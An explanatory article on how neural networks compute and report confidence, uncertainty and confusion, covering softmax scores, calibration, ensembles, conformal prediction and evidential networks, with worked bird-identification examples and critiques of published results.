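# Telling users whether a neural network is confident, uncertain or confused

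## What a reported state is and how the simplest ones are computed

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a species name or a written reply. It produces an output for almost any input, and its wrong answers often look like its right ones. Some systems therefore attach a *reported state* to each answer, which is a label, number, phrase or visual sign that indicates how sure the model is. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning and statistics, study how to compute these states, and researchers in human–computer interaction study what people do when they see them.

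iRecord, a British system for wildlife records, shows such a state with its image recognition. A user photographs a moth and the app lists the three species with the highest scores. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, explain that the system converts the probabilities behind this list into colours: red for 0 to 39%, amber for 40 to 69%, green for 70 to 100%.

A chatbot can display the same kind of sign. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an interview study, used a mock-up of a conversation in which a user asks about a medication's side effects. The chatbot asks for more detail in a message marked as high confidence. After the user supplies the detail, the chatbot's next reply is marked as low confidence. One version of the design showed these levels as "high" and "low", and another showed them as 85% and 30%.

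In both cases, the state is meant to help the user decide what to do next. A user might accept a green identification, check a low-confidence reply with a pharmacist, or provide more information, such as a sharper photograph or the dose of the drug. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought of the indicator as a guide to how much checking to do.

Words like "sure" and "confident" are shorthand throughout. The system has only numbers, and a designer decides which numbers earn which word.

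### From scores to probabilities

A classifier assigns its input to one class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, which researchers call a logit and which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and then divides each result by the total. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

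pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score for class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Take an imaginary classifier that knows three birds: crow, rook and jackdaw. For one photograph it computes the scores 2.26, 2.24 and 0. The exponentials are 9.58, 9.39 and 1, their total is about 19.98, and the probabilities come out at 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five to every score would leave them unchanged. They also always add up to 1 across the listed answers, so if the only options are crow, rook and jackdaw, those three would still share 100% when the photograph shows a magpie.

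How finely the list divides the possible answers also matters. In *Iphone app AI percentages*, a thread on the user forum of the nature platform iNaturalist, a user was puzzled that the app had matched a photograph to the plant *Trillium erectum* at 29.9% and to its genus, *Trillium*, at 84.2%. Another user explained that the species scores add up to 100% and that a genus's score is the sum of the scores for its species. The scores nearly settle the genus but leave the species open, so whether a designer should call the output "confident" depends on which of the two the user wanted to know.

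A language model also uses softmax, but its list is a vocabulary of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. It computes a new distribution over the whole vocabulary at every step of the reply. A probability of 0.9 at one step means that the token is a likely continuation of the text so far, not that the finished statement has a 90% chance of being true. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare, where "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer but different strings of tokens.

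Sampling avoids this by putting the same question to the model several times, grouping the replies that share a meaning, and counting the replies in each group. Other methods read the network's hidden states, the numbers its intermediate layers compute on the way to an output. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) describes a version of the image model Swin Transformer whose last hidden layer holds 1,536 such numbers, from which the model computes its scores for 1,000 classes. A language model can also write a statement of its own confidence, which researchers call verbalised confidence.

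### From probabilities to a label

Suppose the bird classifier receives three photographs: a crow in good light, a young bird that could be a crow or a rook, and a distant silhouette.

| Photograph | Crow | Rook | Jackdaw | Top probability | Margin | Top two together | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow in good light | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Young bird | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
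| Silhouette | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.58 |

The top probability is the simplest measure and the one that most displays rest on. The margin is the gap between the two leading classes. Entropy takes in the whole distribution and measures how spread out it is. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines it as

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For the crow in good light the three terms are 0.057, 0.152 and 0.066, which add up to 0.27. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes it can reach at most 1.585 bits, when each has exactly a third, so the silhouette is very nearly as uncertain as this classifier can get.

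Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, list the top probability, the margin, entropy and the ratio of the two leading probabilities among the standard measures. None of these identifies confusion on its own. The margin is tiny for both the young bird and the silhouette. Entropy can be nearly the same for cases that a user would want to distinguish. An even split between crow and rook gives 1 bit, and a distribution of 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115, where the crow has a clear lead, gives the same value to one decimal place. The young bird stands out because two classes hold nearly all the probability *and* neither leads.

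A workable rule therefore needs more than one test:

1. If the top probability is at least 0.80, show "confident".
2. Otherwise, if the top two together reach 0.90 and the margin is at most 0.10, show "confused between" and name the two.
3. Otherwise, show "uncertain".

The crow in good light gets "confident", the young bird gets "confused between crow and rook", and the silhouette gets "uncertain", with no clear rival to name. "Confused" is more useful to a birdwatcher than "uncertain" because it points to the feature worth a closer look. Applying iRecord's colour bands to these numbers would produce a similar distinction by accident, with two ambers and a red for the young bird and three reds for the silhouette.

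The thresholds in this rule are arbitrary, and moving them changes the labels while the network stays exactly as it was. Raise the first one to 0.97 and the well-lit crow becomes "uncertain". Lower the 0.90 to 0.65 and the silhouette becomes "confused between crow and rook". Two published cases show the same thing with a real model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and one as "stone wall" at 88%. With a threshold of 0.80 a user would see two confident mistakes, with 0.85 one, and with 0.90 none. (The stricter threshold would also strip the label from many correct answers, so it is no free improvement.)

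The right threshold for accepting an answer depends on how much worse a mistake is than the trouble of checking. Suppose a wrong identification is ten times as bad as a check, and a check always finds the right answer. If the harm of a check is 1, accepting an answer that has probability p of being right does an average harm of 10 × (1 − p), so the user should accept when p is above 0.9. If a mistake is only twice as bad as a check, the threshold drops to 0.5. A medication chatbot and a moth app should therefore use different thresholds, even if they run on the same model.

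Researchers use these terms differently. Yousefzadeh uses "confusion" for inputs near the boundary between classes, but proposes a single ambiguity measure to detect those inputs, unfamiliar inputs, and inputs altered to fool the model. Le and colleagues accept either the top probability or a figure derived from entropy as a confidence score. Valdenegro-Toro uses "confidence" for any number, on any scale, that tends to rise with the chance of being right.

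A model is *confident* when one answer scores above a threshold that the designer has set, and *uncertain* when no answer does, whatever the cause. An uncertain model is *confused* if the evidence supports two or more answers but is not enough to choose between them. The other kind of uncertainty is *ignorance*, in which the model has little evidence for any answer. A single softmax distribution is not enough to tell the two apart. For example, the silhouette's flat distribution could come from a bird that resembles all three species or from a picture unlike anything in the training set, and the three numbers would be the same.

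### Calibration

The calculation with costs works only if p is the actual chance that the answer is right, a property researchers call calibration. In Guo and colleagues' example, if a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. At every other level of confidence, the share of correct predictions should likewise match the confidence.

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

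ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right, so the accuracy in that bin is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two are right, so the accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. With five answers in a bin, accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.2, so it could not have matched 0.9.

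Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer image network was considerably more confident than it was accurate, while a much older five-layer network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Newer large networks are not necessarily overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so a designer has to measure calibration for the specific model being used.

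Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues favoured, divides every raw score by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax step. They fit the temperature on examples held back from training. Scaling changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities for the well-lit crow change from 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08. The highest is now below the 0.80 threshold, so the label changes from "confident" to "uncertain" even though the network itself is the same.

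Skinner and Hutchinson call it risky to read iRecord's probabilities as the chance that an identification is correct, partly because the number of training images varies greatly between species. They give the danger of overconfidence as the reason for using colours. Colours remove false precision but do not correct poor calibration, because a score of 75% turns green whether such scores are right three times in four or only half the time. Skinner and Hutchinson report that higher scores were more likely to be correct, but they do not give the accuracy of each colour.

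### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Researchers use the term discrimination for a separate property, the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. They usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

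The ten answers above contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer is ahead in 2. That gives (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence scores:

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Shown as "confident" at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (four right), 0.6 for five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 | Five, of which four are right |
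| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.99 for the six right, 0.95 for the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | All ten |

A model that gets six answers in ten right and reports 0.6 confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, gives this as the reason to report AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores distinguish the two, alongside ECE, which measures calibration.

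Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected twenty replies per question from the language model GPT-5-mini, each with a confidence score, adjusted the scores to match observed accuracy, and used the adjusted scores to decide which questions to pass to people. The combination got 69.3% right, against 68.9% for the model alone. The gain was small partly because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was also similar for its right and wrong answers, so the scores could not be used to identify those questions.

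The ranking can also be good while the numbers are off. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 on seven sets of questions and found an average AUROC of 0.81 with an ECE of 0.16.

This second fault is much easier to fix. In the last row of the table, a threshold of 0.97 would separate right answers from wrong ones without error, so a designer could use the data to fix the display without changing the model. No threshold can separate them when every answer has a confidence of 0.6. Discrimination is therefore the first thing to look for in a display with two or three labels. Calibration matters most when the user sees the number itself.

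Accuracy is a third, separate property. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores language models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model in the test, with 82.7% of its answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored almost as well, at 0.105, with only 70.5% of answers right.

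### Reliance

A reported state needs a good score, but someone also has to act on it. *Reliance* means accepting the model's answer or following its advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so rejecting a correct answer is also a failure.

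Experimenters need a stricter definition of over-reliance, because someone who had already reached the same wrong answer alone has not relied on the model. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) recorded each participant's own decision before showing the model's suggestion. It then measured over-reliance by checking whether participants switched when the suggestion was wrong and differed from their first decision.

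All these definitions depend on the outcome, so they can count a sensible decision as over-reliance. Someone who accepts twenty answers from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a confidence of 0.95, will on average accept one wrong answer. Accepting that answer counts as over-reliance, even if nothing on the screen could have warned them. Some over-reliance will remain with any reported state that falls short of certainty.

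A careless user can also score well under these definitions. Skinner and Hutchinson's team ran the main iRecord classifier on more than 6.2 million images from accepted records, and its first suggestion was the correct species for 83% of them. A user who accepted every first suggestion without looking at the colours would have relied on the classifier appropriately for 83% of the images, but over-relied on it every time it was wrong. For mosses, the first suggestion was right for 14% of images, so the same habit would have been appropriate 14% of the time.

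## Formal methods that separate confusion from ignorance

A probability of one half can describe two different situations, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who has no idea which way it might be biased. Only the second person would learn anything about its bias by tossing it a hundred times. Similarly, the three nearly equal probabilities for the distant silhouette in the bird example fit confusion and ignorance equally well.

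A system needs more than the network's class probabilities to tell confusion from ignorance. Researchers have mainly tried measuring disagreement between several networks, the input's distance from the training data, and the amount of evidence for each class.

### Disagreement between networks

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more information of the same kind leaves it where it was. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person with no Swahili is as unsure of that as of a coin toss, but a dictionary settles it. (It means head.)

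The distinction may make no difference to someone who has to choose an answer immediately, and many Bayesian statisticians dismiss it for that reason. It matters when the person can wait, decline, or look for more information, and most users who are told a network's state can do at least one of these.

A common way to estimate the two kinds is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the outputs. Researchers call the resulting group an ensemble. Its members should agree where the training data settle the answer and drift apart where the data leave it open. The calculation splits entropy into two parts:

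entropy of the average distribution = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the uncertainty that remains within each network, and it represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the remainder, which measures how much the networks disagree and represents the epistemic part.

Take two members and two classes:

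| First member | Second member | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A display showing only the average would read 50% in all three rows. In the first row, both networks' outputs indicate that the case is ambiguous. In the second, the networks make confident but opposite predictions, so the training data evidently did not determine the answer.

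An ensemble requires several networks. Dropout, a substitute that needs only one, runs it several times with a random part switched off. Neither method guarantees that its members will disagree about an unfamiliar input. The members share a design and training data, and if they all make the same mistake, mutual information is close to zero.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on which features the system can use. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a young crow and a young rook might be impossible to tell apart in a photograph but easy to distinguish by their calls. This uncertainty is aleatoric for a system that accepts only photographs, but the user can resolve it by supplying a recording if the system accepts those too.

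### Two reasons to decline

Classifiers that may refuse to answer go back to at least 1970. The two classical grounds for refusing are that the input is ambiguous, with no class far enough ahead of the others, or that it lies far from everything in the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that papers on the "reject option" use the same term for both, although a rule based on class probabilities mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty and a rule based on distance captures epistemic uncertainty.

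A system that applies both tests can return one class, several classes or none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe one that Hechtlinger and colleagues built in 2019. For each class, a separate density model estimates how common inputs like the present one are among that class's training examples. The system lists every class whose density passes a threshold. It would list "crow" for the well-lit crow, "crow, rook" for the young bird, and no class for a photograph of the inside of a pocket. The densities don't have to add up to 100% as softmax probabilities do, so they can all be low at once. However, estimating a density usually takes a lot of data, and there is no obvious place to set the threshold.

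Yousefzadeh uses two distances instead of densities, both measured in the network's last hidden layer. The first is the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The second is the distance to the convex hull of a class's training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. An input inside the hull of its class and far from any boundary is a safe case. An input near a boundary is open to confusion, one far outside every hull is unfamiliar, and some inputs are both.

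These distances carry a lot of information. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, assigning each test image to the nearest hull was right 94.40% of the time, against 94.37% for the softmax scores. For a large image model, each of the two distances takes about a tenth of a second or less to compute. Yousefzadeh also generates a short text that explains an ambiguous result by pointing to training images and boundaries, which would be more use to a birdwatcher than the single ambiguity score. (The preprint is a rough one, and still contains a drafting note that marks one of its own passages as wrong.)

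### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction arrives at a list of answers by another route. The designer chooses a rate, say 90%, and the method builds a *prediction set* for each input, which is a list of candidates that contains the right answer at that rate. The simplest version works on top of any trained classifier:

1. Hold back some labelled photographs from training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true species. A high score marks a photograph on which the classifier did badly.
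3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, list every species whose own score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.68. The list then includes every species with a probability of at least 0.32, so the list is "crow" for the well-lit crow and "crow, rook" for the young bird.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new photograph with the other 99 by the scores of their true species. If all 100 photographs come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate classifier produces long lists.

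What the method promises is an average over all inputs, which statisticians call marginal coverage:

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.1 in the example. It makes no such promise for a particular kind of photograph. If four photographs in five show crows, lists that contain the right answer for 98% of crows and 60% of everything else still meet the target. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast this with conditional coverage, which would have to hold for each input separately. That is what a patient wants from a medical test, and it is much harder to provide.

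The list separates confusion from ignorance poorly, because the method still works from one softmax distribution. With the cut-off at 0.68, the silhouette gets "crow, rook", the same list as the young bird, because jackdaw narrowly misses at 0.31. With a target of 80% and a cut-off of, say, 0.55, the silhouette would get an empty list, which seems to signal ignorance but again reflects only a low top probability.

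An unfamiliar input removes the guarantee. If the photograph shows a magpie, no list drawn from crow, rook and jackdaw can contain the right answer, and if the classifier gives jackdaw 0.95, the user sees a list containing only jackdaw. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, explain that the cut-off comes from labelled examples with the same distribution as the test inputs, so the method suits only settings where nothing new turns up. A known species in an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as one from a night camera, also breaks the assumption of a shared distribution. Later experiments with classifiers address whether people make better decisions when they see such a list.

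### Counting the evidence

The last layer of an evidential network outputs a non-negative number for each class, which counts as the amount of evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. With three classes, it describes which triples of probabilities are likely. Parameters of (1, 1, 1) make every triple equally likely, and large parameters concentrate the distribution around one triple.

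With K classes and S as the sum of the parameters, the quantities are

expected probability of class k = αₖ / S

belief in class k = (αₖ − 1) / S

vacuity = K / S

Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. It is 1 when the network has found no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Vacuity and the beliefs always add up to 1. *Dissonance* measures conflict between the beliefs. It computes a balance between each class's belief and each rival's, which is 1 when the two are equal and 0 when one of them is 0. It then averages each class's balances, giving more weight to rivals with more belief, multiplies that average by the class's own belief, and adds up the results for all the classes.

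*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with the first three cases below. The last two are possible origins of the silhouette.

| Parameters | Expected probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
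| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| (144, 132, 124) | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 1.58 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| (1.44, 1.32, 1.24) | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities and entropy, but in one the network has plenty of evidence, split among three classes, and in the other it has almost none. A display could show "confused between crow, rook and jackdaw" for the first case and "unfamiliar picture" for the second.

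Zhao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, proves such relations in general and argues that the epistemic and aleatoric measures from the ensemble formula separate the two cases no better than entropy does. This is slightly overstated for three classes. Applied to a Dirichlet distribution, the formula gives mutual information of 0.38 bits for (1, 1, 1), where the network has no evidence, and 0.01 bits for (50, 50, 50), a clear difference. But 0.38 bits is only a quarter of the total uncertainty. With 1,000 classes and no evidence, mutual information is about 0.6 bits out of 10, and the formula assigns the other 94% to ambiguity. A designer who relied on that split would tell users that a completely unfamiliar image was mostly ambiguous.

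Zhao also tested the measures on six networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other and products that people buy together. Dissonance was the best signal of a wrong classification, and vacuity was the best signal that an item belonged to a category withheld from training. The vacuity result is partly due to the training method, which assigns less evidence to items at a greater distance from labelled ones, so vacuity here partly measures that distance.

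Without such help, an evidential network can be overconfident about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues show this on a toy problem with three clusters of points, where a plain evidential network is confident even in empty regions far from all three. They add a second network that generates artificial unfamiliar images during training, and a loss function that rewards high vacuity on those images. They report a 7% improvement over the best competing method at telling CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. The network therefore has to learn to assign low evidence to unfamiliar inputs, and how well this works on real images depends on how well the artificial ones represent them.

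### Plausibilities that need not share 100%

Fan and colleagues set out to produce both states from one network. For each class, the network outputs a *plausibility* between 0 and 1, which measures how compatible the evidence is with that class. Plausibilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so crow and rook can both be at 0.9, and all the classes can be near 0.

The method then multiplies these numbers as if they were independent probabilities. Writing plᵢ for the plausibility of class i:

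belief in class i = plᵢ × the product of (1 − plⱼ) over all the other classes

ignorance = the product of (1 − plⱼ) over all the classes

confusion = 1 − ignorance − the sum of the beliefs

Belief is evidence that fits one class and rules out the rest. Ignorance is what remains when no class fits. Confusion is evidence that fits two or more classes but doesn't distinguish between them.

If two classes have plausibilities of 0.9 and 0.8, belief in the first is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and belief in the second is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Ignorance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and confusion is the remaining 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both plausibilities are 0.1 instead, each belief is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, ignorance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and confusion is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Softmax would give (0.5, 0.5) for any two equal scores, whether they were high or low.

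With more than two classes, the method can also identify which ones the network is confusing. If crow, rook and jackdaw have plausibilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1, the confusion specific to crow and rook is 0.9 × 0.85 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.69. Confusion among all three is 0.08.

The designer sets a threshold, say 0.80. If the belief in one class reaches it, the system names that class. Otherwise, it combines classes by adding their beliefs and the confusion they share. In the first two-class example, the total is 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.98, so the system answers "one of these two". In the second, the total is only 0.19, so the system declines to answer.

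Training uses ordinary labels, one per image. Most of the loss function comes from evidential networks, with belief replacing evidence. Fan and colleagues add a term that pushes the plausibility of the correct class towards 1 − ignorance, so that any evidence should at least be compatible with the right answer. Removing this term lowered the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images only from 0.970 to 0.962 on one test, so most of the performance seems to come from the multiplication scheme.

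Their main test looks at images that the network got wrong and asks whether confusion points to the class it should have chosen. They ranked images by the confusion between the predicted class and each other class, and computed the AUROC:

| Image collection | Classes | Softmax | Best rival | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.634 | 0.709 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.573 | 0.799 | 0.900 |
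| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,000 | 0.582 | 0.628 | 0.976 |

Providing the extra information barely reduced accuracy, from 95.2% with softmax to 95.0% on CIFAR-10. However, the gap in the table probably overstates the method's advantage, because the other methods have no output for confusion and Fan and colleagues used the difference between class probabilities instead. The test also covers only misclassified images, and a user does not know which those are.

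In a second test, closer to what a display would do, the system could add guesses for the misclassified CIFAR-10 images, starting where confusion was highest. At an average of one added guess per image, 62% of these guesses were right, compared with 33% for the next best method.

The test of ignorance used two mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and images from other collections, with all the outside images treated as an eleventh class. Results were scored by macro-F1, an average over the classes that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The ignorance measure scored 80.5 on one mixture, against 75.1 for the best competing method and 64.2 for softmax. On the other mixture, it led the best competing method by only about a point, 76.8 to 75.7.

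Two images show the intended behaviour. In one, the network misclassified a horse as a dog, but confusion between the two was high, so a display could have offered both labels. The other was blurred and had almost no content, and ignorance was very high.

The multiplication makes both measures depend on the number of classes. If every plausibility is 0.1, ignorance is 0.81 with two classes, 0.35 with ten, and 0.00003 with a hundred, while confusion rises from 0.01 to 0.26 to more than 0.999. With a long list of classes, an image that slightly resembles all of them would therefore count as confused. A network can learn lower plausibilities to compensate, but a designer cannot reuse one system's threshold in another. Fan and colleagues report that the scale of both measures varies between collections and between network designs, but they do not determine the cause.

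### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

When an app reports that a bird could be a crow or a rook, a birdwatcher will want to know which parts of the image to check. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, June 2026) turns vacuity and dissonance into heat maps over the image. The method uses an evidential network and an existing technique that estimates how much each pixel contributes to each class. The vacuity map is high at pixels that don't contribute to any class with much belief. The dissonance map is high at pixels that contribute to a similar degree to two classes, each with a belief above 0.1.

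In one example, the network sees an image of a cat and assigns a belief of 0.35 to cat and 0.37 to dog, with a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. This is confusion in the ordinary sense. The dissonance map highlights the relevant part of the image, the face and upper body, where cats and dogs share features.

In the next, more troubling example, the photograph shows the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist in the air, and the network has no class for statues. Its belief splits between parachute (0.47) and church (0.33), with a dissonance of 0.65 and a vacuity of only 0.21. These numbers indicate conflict far more than missing evidence, even though the network has never learned the main object. The conflict is also odd, because nothing in the picture looks like both a parachute and a church. The network assigned each of two separate objects to the nearest class it had. A user who read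 "confused between parachute and church" would be badly misled, although the map would at least show that the two answers belong to different parts of the image.

For a brain scan in an Alzheimer's collection, Jeong and colleagues report beliefs of 0.49 for very mild and 0.36 for mild dementia, a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37. They interpret this as evidence that is both conflicting and insufficient, which would suit the early stages of the disease. But the figures are inconsistent, because beliefs and vacuity must add up to 1, and beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 leave at most 0.15 for vacuity. With a vacuity that low, the evidence is mostly conflicting rather than insufficient.

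The maps were tested by deleting pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and comparing the effects. Averaged over five image collections, the difference in the expected direction was 0.44 for maps of belief, 0.17 for vacuity and 0.14 for dissonance. The two kinds of uncertainty map are therefore much weaker than the belief maps, which show what supports the answer. The dissonance figure also rests partly on little data, since only 5 handwritten digits and 33 brain scans showed any dissonance.

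Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a more fundamental limit. The network computes its beliefs once, for the whole image, and the method then spreads them over the pixels. A red patch therefore does not mean that the network evaluated that region on its own and produced an unclear result. Testing for that would require running the network on each region separately, which might take fifty times as much computation.

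### Doubts about the measures

Vacuity is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but some of the evidence that it does was an artefact. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) tried to reproduce published results for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Llama3-8B was trained on one set of science questions, and other question sets served as the unfamiliar inputs. Published AUROCs for this task were between 0.85 and 0.95, but McNamara could reach them only with the original code.

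The cause was the K in K / S. The code counted four answer options for the familiar questions and five for two of the unfamiliar sets, although 99.5% of the questions in those sets have four. Counting five instead of four while S stays the same multiplies vacuity by 1.25, for the unfamiliar questions only. The original code also took in the model's evidence for a fifth letter, "E", that was not among the options. McNamara ran it again with matching counts, both for a standard evidential network and for IB-EDL, the variant behind the published results:

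| Unfamiliar questions | Standard, five counted | Standard, four counted | IB-EDL, five counted | IB-EDL, four counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Mathematics (MMLU) | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

The original code had the right count for mathematics, and McNamara added the wrong one as a check. With the count corrected, vacuity is barely better than guesswork on the easy science questions. In a separate check, raising the count from four to eight for only the unfamiliar questions increased the AUROC from 0.581 to 0.926, with no change to the model. Raising it for both groups left the AUROC at 0.581. The faulty setting seems to have started in one project's code and spread to at least two others.

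McNamara keeps the claim narrow. The unfamiliar science questions resemble the familiar ones, so even a good detector might well find little difference, and vacuity still works on mathematics. Each figure also comes from a single training run. This particular error does not arise in image classifiers, because their list of classes is the same for every picture. The result therefore does not undermine the image experiments of Hu and colleagues, but a chatbot that used vacuity to flag unfamiliar questions would need new tests.

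A more basic objection is that evidential networks may not measure a lack of knowledge. McNamara cites a 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, who argue that these networks may fail to capture epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense and may succeed at practical tasks for other reasons. In a survey, Gao and colleagues call the formula K / S "somewhat arbitrary". The objection has some merit, because true epistemic uncertainty depends on how much relevant data the model was trained on, whereas "evidence" in these networks is one more output fitted to class labels. An evidence count of 50 for "crow" does not mean that the model was trained on 50 crows. Hu and colleagues concede that the standard loss function does not directly measure the quality of the Dirichlet distribution.

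The ensemble formula's split is also open to dispute, because the same ignorance has different values under different theories. If we treat every bias as equally likely for the coin of unknown bias, its total entropy of 1 bit divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an alternative that measures epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set of possible distributions. That gap is 1 bit for the unknown coin, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic, and 0 for the coin known to be fair. This matches intuition better, but someone who starts from the set of every possible prior belief can learn nothing from data, because the extreme members of the set stay extreme whatever the data show.

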